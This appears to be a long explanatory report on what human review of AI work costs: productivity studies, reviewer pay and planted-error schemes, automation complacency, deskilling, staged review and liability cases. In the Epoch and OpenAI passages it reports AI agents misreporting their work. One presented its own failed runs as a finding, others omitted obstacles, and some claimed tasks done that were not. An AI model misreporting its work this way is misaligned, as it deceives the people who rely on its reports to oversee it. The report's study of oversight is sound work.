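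The developers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, so review alone doesn't explain the result. Writing prompts, waiting for answers and discarding bad ones must have mattered too. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Those tools are now very old. METR repeated the experiment with newer ones and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The 2025 figure is therefore no guide to how AI affects programmers' speed today. But the 2025 trial still showed that people can be wrong by almost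 40 percentage points about how much time a tool saves them, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that rely on such estimates.

Both experiments timed only the person using the AI, so they didn't measure the extra work that may fall to colleagues who have to approve the output. lambpetros cites two studies of this effect. Xu and colleagues found that after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot arrived, core developers on open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own, because less experienced contributors were producing more code that needed review. Song and colleagues found that teams on GitHub contributed 5.9% more code with Copilot but needed 8% more time to coordinate and combine it.

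Two companies have published larger effects. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes and that review times rose by 91%. If reviewers were working for all of that time, the total time spent on review nearly quadrupled. But changes can wait in a queue before anyone opens them, so the actual work probably increased less. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, examined 470 open-source changes in *State of AI vs Human Code Generation* (2025) and found an average of 10.8 problems in AI-assisted changes and 6.5 in human ones. Both companies benefit if customers believe that AI has made review harder, but their results agree in direction with the academic ones. All of these studies cover tools that leave a person in charge of each change. Agents that write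 whole features on their own could add more to reviewers' work, or less if they also test their code properly.

### Rework in offices

Office work rarely leaves a record of who checked what, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. The software company Workday surveyed 3,200 employees for *Beyond Productivity* (2026) and concluded that nearly 40% of the time AI saved went on correcting, rewriting and checking its output. At that rate, someone who saves five hours a week would keep about three. Both figures could be far off, because the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own time.

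Some of the rework falls on people who never used the AI. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, surveyed 1,150 American office workers. Forty percent said that in the past month a colleague had sent them AI-made work that looked finished but wasn't much use, and each case took them nearly two hours to sort out. The sender may honestly report that AI saved her an hour. Suppose she saves an hour on each of ten memos, but one takes a colleague two hours to sort out. The firm still gains eight hours, but it would gain nothing if half of the memos were that bad.

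Denmark has better data, because researchers there can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) did this for 25,000 workers in occupations where chatbots seemed useful. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use them. Some teachers, for example, now had to check whether pupils had done their own homework. Pay and working hours hardly changed.

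Not all of the new tasks were supervision, and the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when few offices had AI agents. But the example of the teachers shows that a firm would miss part of the cost if it studied only the people who use AI.

### How often people step in

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. In 68% of the systems, the agent took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of those asked how they checked that the agent's work was right, 74% relied on people.

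The teams mostly chose these limits themselves. They told Pan and colleagues that they gave up some of an agent's abilities to keep it reliable. In one case, an agent recommends how to repair a company's systems, and an engineer makes the repair. In another, an agent always checks insurance coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks.

Having a person approve an agent's work every ten steps takes more of her time but limits how much work a mistake can spoil. Suppose a job takes 60 steps and she needs five minutes to catch up and approve each batch of ten, for a total of half an hour. If she reviewed the work only at the end, she might need just ten minutes, but a mistake in step 3 could have spoiled the 57 steps after it.

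Watching agents while they work may take little of people's time. Two thirds of the teams could accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background while people did something else.

Pan and colleagues found many of the survey's respondents through their own professional networks, and only 60 teams answered the question about steps. The data end in November 2025, and agents probably run for longer now because their time horizons have grown so fast. The survey also counts steps, not minutes, so it doesn't show whether an intervention took one click or an afternoon.

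*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) is a case study of an agent system from Zafin, a banking software company, working on the company's own code. People had to steer, correct or guide the system an average of 2.9 times per request, but the median was 2, so some requests needed far more help than others. A manager who plans for the median would expect 200 interventions for every 100 requests and then face 290.

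In the case study, requests for one of the two products took an average of 9.4 rounds of work and 2.6 human interventions, while requests for the other took 6.7 rounds but three interventions. More rounds didn't mean more human work, because the system fixed some of its problems without help.

### Why 97% accuracy can still mean checking everything

The cost of review depends on how often an agent fails and whether anyone can predict where it will fail. Suppose the shop gets 100 kinds of easy ticket, all equally common, and can choose between two agents that are both right 97% of the time. One always fails on the same three kinds, while the other fails on 3% of the tickets of every kind.

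| | Fails on three known kinds | Fails on 3% of every kind |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop does | Gives those three kinds to people | Reviews every ticket |
| Cost per ticket | $0.73 | $3.24 |

At the earlier prices, the unpredictable agent costs more than four times as much. Skipping review wouldn't help, because the uncaught errors would bring its cost to $3.50.

Today's best models seem closer to the unpredictable kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model had to be right on every try at all four variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%. Given several tries, they could succeed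 on every group of questions. Because their failures were inconsistent, a firm can't simply list the questions they are unable to answer.

The shop can still make a partial list. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the shop could send every ticket with a photograph to a person and check the rest less often.

These percentages don't belong in the ticket formula. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the models did worse than they would on easy questions in general. They also tested single answers without tools. An agent might do better if it can run a program to check its count, but it would do worse if it based 30 further steps on a wrong one.

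The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate long tasks from its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt and no human help. The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch tested six newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met its standard for employees.

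In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt it. To catch the error, she would have had to open the failed runs and have enough experience to suspect the output limit.

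Hong and colleagues call a 65% score a failed task because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. That is right if the aim is to remove the person, but a flawed draft can still save time. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements and takes ten hours to write from scratch, and an agent's draft meets 13 of them. If checking the draft takes two hours and repairing the other seven takes four, the draft saves four hours. But if one of the seven is the design of the experiment, the person may have to start again and lose the two hours she spent checking, even though the draft's score is still 65%.

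Epoch has partly automated basic chart-making in its daily work. It dropped the task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. A wrong chart can still mislead people, but a colleague who knows the data can check a simple one quickly.

An agent's account of what went wrong may be incomplete or false, so using it to save on review calls for caution. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than the previous model in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. lambpetros cites a laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed a task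 when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

An agent's report can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but the reviewer still has to check the work. Some checks take little effort. For example, an ordinary program can confirm that a file exists or that a payment went through, without relying on anything the agent wrote.

### When an unreliable agent is still worth trying

An agent that usually fails can still pay for itself if recognising its failures costs little. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Since then, Claude Opus 4.8 has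 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%.

Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $500 for a task. Letting an agent try first costs $10, and deciding whether the result is good enough takes $40 worth of the client's time. If it isn't, she discards it and hires the freelancer.

| Agent's success rate | Average saving on the freelancer | Gain after paying $50 for the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $12.50 | −$37.50 |
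| 8.3% | $41.50 | −$8.50 |
| 15.8% | $79.00 | +$29.00 |

The break-even success rate is $50 divided by $500, or 10%. If judging the work took $100 of the client's time instead of $40, the agent would have to succeed 22% of the time. The calculation assumes that she always recognises good work and loses nothing by waiting. But it shows that better models can make an agent worthwhile long before it is reliable, provided someone checks everything it produces.

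### Hours saved, hours spent

A software team can do the same calculation using hours as the unit. In this invented example, a code change takes six hours to write by hand and another hour to review and repair.

| Average hours per change | By hand | Agent, familiar code | Agent, tangled old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 6.0 | – | – |
| Writing instructions | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Watching and answering questions | – | 0.25 | 0.5 |
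| Reviewing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Correcting | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dealing with incidents | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.0 | 7.25 |

Using the agent saves four hours per change on familiar code but adds 15 minutes per change on the old code. A manager who compared only the six hours it takes to write a change to the old code by hand with the one hour it takes to instruct the agent would see a saving of five hours.

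On the old code, the agent is close to breaking even. Half of its changes need four hours of repairs, so correction averages two hours per change. The agent would start to save time if that share fell from 50% to below 44%, or if better tests cut the review from three hours to less than two and three quarters. A new model could easily make that difference, so the team should repeat the calculation whenever it changes models.

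But the total does not show who does the work. Suppose a senior engineer does all the reviewing and handles the incidents, while junior engineers do everything else. A change made by hand takes 6.25 junior hours and 0.75 senior hours. With the agent on familiar code, it takes 1.25 junior hours and 1.75 senior hours.

The team has four juniors, who each have 25 hours a week for this work, and one senior, who has 21. By hand, they finish 16 changes a week, and the senior has nine hours to spare. With the agent, the juniors could produce 80 changes a week, but the senior has time for only 12. The team's output falls by a quarter, even though each change takes less than half as many hours.

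The team could train juniors to review, write more automatic tests or keep doing some changes by hand. It could also send all 80 changes to the senior. Each would still nominally have a reviewer, but the senior would have about 16 minutes for it instead of an hour and three quarters.

Anthropic's own figures are the best evidence that a company can get past this bottleneck. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

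Anthropic's engineers can't be reviewing all this code the way they used to. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to review it with the same care. Anthropic must be relying on automated checks, reading much less of each change, or producing a lot of code that needs little attention, and probably all three. This is strong evidence that supervision doesn't have to grow in proportion to output. A company wouldn't hand nine tenths of its programming to agents for months if they took up more time than they saved.

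Neither figure includes the hours engineers spend directing and reviewing agents, so they don't show the cost of supervision. More code isn't the same as more useful work, since an agent may write 300 lines where a person would have written 100. Anthropic also sells Claude and knows it better than any customer does. Programming suits agents unusually well, because a team can run tests automatically and reverse a bad change. By contrast, one of the AI insurance agents that Pan and colleagues describe gets feedback only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

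### What the accounts leave out

A firm's accounts show some of these costs clearly and others not at all.

| Cost | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Fees for the model | An invoice |
| Software that logs what agents do | An invoice |
| Staff hired only to review | Payroll, as a separate item |
| Existing staff who write instructions, watch and review | Payroll, mixed with their other work |
| Corrections by colleagues who receive the work | Payroll, usually in another department |
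| Refunds and repairs after an incident | The accounts, if someone connects them with the agent |
| Errors that customers absorb | Nowhere |

The costs that companies record are often the smaller ones. lambpetros estimates from suppliers' price lists that logging software costs a medium-sized team $5,000 to $15,000 a year, not counting the time engineers spend connecting it. In the software team above, the senior engineer's 21 hours a week would cost about $100,000 a year at $100 an hour. As in the invoice example, this wouldn't appear as extra spending because her salary wouldn't change.

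Many firms also lack a baseline to compare their agent against. Only 39% of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% thought no meaningful comparison existed. Several of the interviewed teams considered the cost of running a model negligible next to an expert's pay, so they bought the best model available. That makes sense, but it also means the experts' time is the cost most worth measuring.

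Some benefits also go unrecorded, such as when an agent writes tests for old code that nobody had time to test before. A firm that counted every minute of supervision but ignored these gains would stop using some good agents.

The missing numbers are fairly easy to collect. lambpetros suggests asking senior engineers to record, for one round of work, the time they spend reviewing, correcting or undoing AI output. He claims that most organisations find two to three times as much as they had assumed, but offers no data. A firm could test this in a couple of weeks, as long as the people who receive the agent's work record their time too, not just those who run it.

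## Does human oversight last as AI becomes more reliable?

Human oversight probably will not last without help as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who almost never finds an error has little reason to keep looking, and she gets little practice at the work she is supposed to check. A firm can address both problems, but only if it designs the reviewer's pay and workload to do so.

### The operator's job in 1983

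In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. When a company automated a plant, the operator still had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Both jobs depended on skills he had stopped using.

An experienced operator could bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshot and had to correct himself. After watching a machine for a long time, the experienced operator might perform like an inexperienced one. He would also be taking over after something had gone wrong, so he would need more skill than usual.

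Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A common remedy was to make operators write down the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her operators sometimes had only seconds to act, whereas someone reviewing a refund can set it aside and look up the order. Sudden takeovers are therefore less of a problem for reviewers of office work, but boredom and lost practice affect them just as much.

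### What it costs to pay for attention

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that the pay needed to keep reviewers consistently attentive rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it happens.

A firm can't see whether a reviewer is concentrating, so it pays her a bonus b whenever the final output is right. Careful checking costs her c in effort. As in the ticket formula, the AI gets a share e of outputs wrong, and careful checking catches a share q of those errors. If she approves everything without looking, she gets the bonus with probability 1 − e. Checking raises that probability by e·q, so it is worth her while only if:

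**b ≥ c / (e·q)**

Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a bonus for each output that goes out without an error. If checking an output costs her $2 of effort and catches 80% of errors, the bonus has to be $25 to make checking worthwhile when the AI errs 10% of the time, and $2,500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. At the 0.1% error rate, a reviewer who checks gets the bonus for 99.98% of outputs and one who doesn't gets it for 99.9%, so the firm pays almost $2,500 per output to get $2 worth of effort.

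The next table assumes that each uncaught error costs $10,000 and that fixing a caught one costs nothing. The last three columns give the average cost per output, including the reviewer's pay and uncaught errors.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed | No review | Review, paid by bonus | Review, if the firm could see effort and pay $2 for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $1,000 | $225 | $202 |
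| 3.5% | $71 | $350 | $141 | $72 |
| 1.8% | $139 | $180 | $174 | $38 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $10 | $2,502 | $4 |

Review is worth its true cost of $2 until the error rate falls to 0.025%. But a firm that has to pay for it with a bonus will stop reviewing at an error rate near 1.8%, when the bonus starts to cost more than the errors that review prevents.

Knowledge at Wharton adds that a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable AI. In the table, an AI that errs 3.5% of the time is cheaper for the firm than one that errs 1.8% of the time. This applies only to a narrow range, because once the error rate falls below about 1.4%, the better AI is cheaper even without review. The loss from giving up review shrinks as the AI improves, from about $142 per output at a 1.8% error rate to $6 at 0.1%.

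The extra money goes to the reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same effect in investment firms. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker does nothing, so the firm has to pay her more to make effort worthwhile.

### Can a cleverer bonus help?

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem is more general. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, average pay must grow at least as fast as 1/e as the error rate e falls, as in the example, where an error rate 100 times lower needs a bonus 100 times higher. They also show that pay must grow without limit under any rule that depends only on whether final outputs are correct, although the minimum they prove for complicated rules grows much more slowly.

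Random audits are one such rule. If the firm audits one output in ten and pays the reviewer a bonus only for audited outputs that turn out right, a reviewer who checks nothing still passes 99.9% of her audits. The firm saves on auditing but needs a bonus ten times as large.

The general proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, but a firm that knows its AI's error rate can pay less by paying for whole batches. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could offer about $4,435 for each error-free batch of 1,000 outputs. A careful reviewer would earn this 82% of the time and an idle one 37% of the time, a difference just large enough to make careful review worthwhile. The firm would pay an average of about $3.63 per output instead of $2,500. But it would have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and a careful reviewer would still earn nothing 18% of the time.

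The firm could also pay for caught errors instead of correct outputs. An idle reviewer would then earn nothing, so a reward of $2,500 per error would cost the firm only $2 a review on average. But a careful reviewer would collect it about once in 1,250 reviews, and few people would accept a job that paid so rarely.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose making such rewards more frequent by having the firm plant known errors in the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer for each one she corrects. If the firm plants an error in one output in 20, a $50 reward makes careful checking worthwhile. A careful reviewer collects it about once every 25 outputs, an average of $2 per output, however rarely the AI makes a mistake. Because she can't tell planted errors from real ones, she has to look for both.

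With this scheme, review stays worthwhile until the AI's own error rate falls to about 0.026%, compared with 0.025% if the firm could see her effort. Making the planted errors would add a little to the cost. Airport scanners already use a similar method, occasionally adding a fake image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag.

A firm can also use planted errors to measure how well its reviewer catches mistakes. If the reviewer caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the firm would know the catch rate to within about 8 percentage points. An AI that errs 0.1% of the time would make 100 real errors in about 100,000 outputs, and the firm wouldn't learn of all the ones its reviewer missed.

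The planted errors have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them and relax the rest of the time. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the firm also needs to remove it before it reaches a customer.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. That is a serious problem for operators who have to act on the computer's readings. A reviewer needs some distrust, but too much will slow her down or lead her to overrule correct answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports a similar side effect in an experiment with bonuses for independent judgement. With the bonuses, people and AI did better together, but the work was more tiring and people finished fewer tasks. The bonuses could also make people rely less on the AI when it was clearly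 better than they were.

In tests on survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues' scheme matched the precision of the alternatives at 70 to 80% lower cost. But the reviewers in those tests were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes. Real reviewers also care about their reputations and keeping their jobs, so the paradox may set in later than the formula implies. They also get bored, and bonuses can't entirely prevent that.

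### When people overrate the AI

A reviewer who wants to do good work may still check too little because she overestimates the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who tries to complete as many successful projects as possible. She sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and she decides how long to spend checking and correcting the result.

In an invented example that uses the formula, a person overseeing AI agents works eight hours a day. Setting up a project takes 30 minutes, and every ten minutes she spends checking removes 63% of the remaining failures.

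| | Her own work on each project after set-up | Successful projects a day |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 17 minutes | 8.3 |
| AI succeeds 29% of the time, and she knows it | 13 minutes | 9.0 |
| AI succeeds 29% of the time, but she thinks 50% | 9 minutes | 8.8 |
| AI succeeds 50% of the time, and she knows it | 9 minutes | 9.8 |
| AI succeeds 50% of the time, but she thinks 75% | None | 8.0 |

If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI helps her. If she overrates it, the upgrade lowers her output from 8.8 projects to 8.0, fewer than she would manage with no AI. Qi and Wang find that underrating the AI is less harmful, because better AI still helps, though more slowly. They expect these misjudgements to last because models change every few months and people often don't learn what would have happened if they had ignored the AI's advice.

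In this model, a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. Even a worker who judges the AI correctly should therefore stop checking once it succeeds 75% of the time, because she gains more by starting another project. Following the same rule in a hospital would be dangerous, because a failure there can injure someone.

Vishnoi (2026) shows that arbitrarily small differences in reviewers' ability to check can lead them to respond very differently to the same AI. In the bonus example, when the AI's error rate is 10%, a $25 bonus is just enough to make checking worthwhile for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, but a reviewer who would catch 78% has no financial reason to check anything.

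### What experiments found

In the best-known experiment on this question, now fairly old, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 recruiters were hired to each judge 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from test scores. Some recruiters got recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. He told these recruiters how accurate their algorithm was.

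Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent longer on each application and followed the recommendations less automatically. They also judged applicants more accurately, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from his reading of the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% with the better one. The better algorithm would have scored 85% alone, so the recruiters made its decisions worse. Collins concludes that a firm should leave people out of simple predictions like this. He also doubts that the main result would replicate, partly because the two groups' instructions differed in several small ways besides the accuracy figure.

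Radiologists have had similar trouble. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of them by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI alone did better than about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They considered its predictions but gave them too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, when they were often based on the same information the radiologists had.

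People also follow AI when it is wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when an AI made misleading suggestions. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of medical students, found that AI helped most where the students' own diagnoses were weakest. But the students didn't seem able to tell reliably when it was helping and when it was misleading them.

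These studies are a poor guide to how people behave when errors are rare, because experimenters need plenty of errors to get a result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for example, 72 physicians each assessed six cases, and the AI's recommendations for three of them contained serious errors inserted deliberately. A physician who sees errors in half of the cases has far more reason to stay alert than one who hasn't seen any for a month. Such experiments may therefore underestimate automation complacency, people's tendency to check a system less when it is usually right.

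### Do unused skills fade?

Doctors can use AI that points out possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and researchers can look for lost skill by counting how many growths the doctors find without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

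*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
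| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is uncertain enough that it could include a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Neither study shows what happens after doctors have used AI for ten years.

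*The Institutional Window* models how much practice people would need to keep their skills. In the basic version of the model, people learn from working through the AI's failures and get worse with every case they leave to it. Suppose one failure teaches a person ten times as much as she forgets by leaving one case to the AI. To keep her skill, she has to work through 50% of cases herself if the AI fails 10% of the time, 91% if it fails 1% of the time and 99% if it fails 0.1% of the time. For radiology, the paper itself estimates that people would have to work through more than 90% of cases, which would cancel most of the savings from automation.

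That result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. In the paper's other version, where they learn something from those cases, the required share still rises with reliability unless people learn equally from both kinds of case, but the rise can be tiny. If the person in the example learns half as much from a case the AI gets right as from a failure, they need to work through 15% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time and 17% when it fails 0.1% of the time.

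A little regular practice may therefore be enough. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them a simulator. The shop could have its reviewers answer one easy ticket in ten without seeing the agent's reply. At the earlier prices, this would add about 43 cents to the average cost of an easy ticket. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that a firm that ignores such effects can lose more than it gains, because extra help from AI can lower productivity once it affects how people develop their skills.

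### Who will review the work in ten years?

Practice maintains the skills of people who already have them. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. She thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute, since people understand and remember little of what they never use. Catalini and colleagues raise a version of the same worry with their Missing Junior Loop, in which agents take over the routine work that trains experts.

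Such a shortage would develop slowly. Suppose a firm has 20 senior reviewers, two of whom retire each year, and ten juniors in five-year training, two of whom finish each year. It stops hiring juniors because an agent can do their work. For five years the juniors it already has replace the seniors who retire, so nothing seems wrong. In the sixth year it has 18 seniors, notices the shortage and starts hiring juniors again. By the time the first of them are trained, the firm has only about ten seniors left.

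One firm could solve this by hiring seniors from its competitors, but that wouldn't work if every firm had stopped training juniors. Each firm has a reason to stop, because a junior it trains can leave for a rival that paid nothing towards her training.

The firm might not need 20 reviewers in ten years, given how fast AI is improving. Juniors may also learn faster with AI than without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But the study covered only six doctors, and they still did the procedures themselves. A junior gets no such practice if an agent does the whole job.

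### Giving reviewers the doubtful cases

A firm can make review less tedious by sending people only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain ten errors, a rate of 0.1%, and a filter picks out the 200 most doubtful outputs, which include eight of the errors. One in 25 of the outputs the reviewer sees now contains an error, instead of one in 1,000. The bonus she needs falls from $2,500 to $62.50, so the firm pays her about $12,400 in total. On average she catches 6.4 errors, which would have cost $64,000.

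*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some evidence for this approach. Participants put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

This works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed inconsistently on easy questions, which makes a reliable filter harder to build. The firm should therefore also review a random sample of the outputs its filter passes. Although random audits do little to motivate reviewers, they are a good way to find errors the filter misses.

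### Reducing review in stages

Utah is testing a schedule that reduces human review as experience with the AI grows. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

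The schedule puts the most review at the start, when it is most useful because nobody knows the error rate and the physician has good reason to be alert. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should be fairly easy to correct.

But 100 patients aren't enough to establish that errors are rare. If the physician finds no errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician catches every mistake. Planting a few errors would help test that assumption.

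Weekly samples are better at detecting a sudden failure than a gradual decline. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumps to 5%, she has a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If it rises gradually to 1%, her chance is 18% in any given week. A firm that copies this schedule should go back to full review whenever the AI model changes, because the earlier results came from a different system.

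### When to stop reviewing

As with the shop's hard tickets, a firm should stop reviewing an AI's work once errors are rare and cheap enough. If an AI errs 0.1% of the time and each error costs $100, including what customers lose, a $2 review prevents an average loss of eight cents. Planting errors or offering reviewers bonuses cannot make that review worth $2.

But an average can hide a serious risk. An agent that misapplies a new refund rule may get thousands of tickets wrong in a day, while a human support worker who makes the same mistake gets only her own tickets wrong. A shop that stops reviewing every ticket should still check a daily sample and limit how much the agent can refund without approval.

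The worst choice is to keep a reviewer who approves everything. The shop still pays her wages, and its managers may give the agent riskier work because they believe someone is checking it. They would do better to spend the money making it easier for customers to report mistakes.

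## Who pays when a deployed AI makes a mistake?

When an AI's mistake leads to a court case, the firm that deployed the AI usually has to pay. But few small losses end up in court, so customers probably bear most of them.

### Dividing up one mistake

Suppose the shop's agent misreads a new rule and cancels 1,000 orders after an employee approves all the cancellations with one click. Each customer then pays $100 more to buy the same thing elsewhere. The AI supplier refunds its $0.50 fee for each ticket the shop can show went wrong, and the shop's insurance covers the part of any loss above $25,000.

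| Who bears the $100,000 loss | 150 customers claim | A regulator makes the shop repay everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $85,000 | $0 |
| Shop | $14,925 | $24,500 |
| AI supplier | $75 | $500 |
| Insurer | $0 | $75,000 |
| Employee | Blame | Blame |

If customers have to claim one by one, the shop bears about 15% of the loss. The supplier pays almost nothing either way, which is realistic, because software contracts usually limit what a supplier owes, often to a year's fees. If the mistake were wrongly refusing refunds, the shop could even profit, since it would keep the refunds owed to customers who didn't claim.

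Insurance policies differ on whether they cover AI errors. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold cover for failures of AI systems since 2018. A firm without cover bears its whole share of the loss, so it still has a reason to review the AI's work. Insurance weakens that reason unless careful firms pay lower premiums.

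### What firms have paid

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

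Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm that had tested its chatbot carefully might therefore not have to pay for a mistake that its tests missed.

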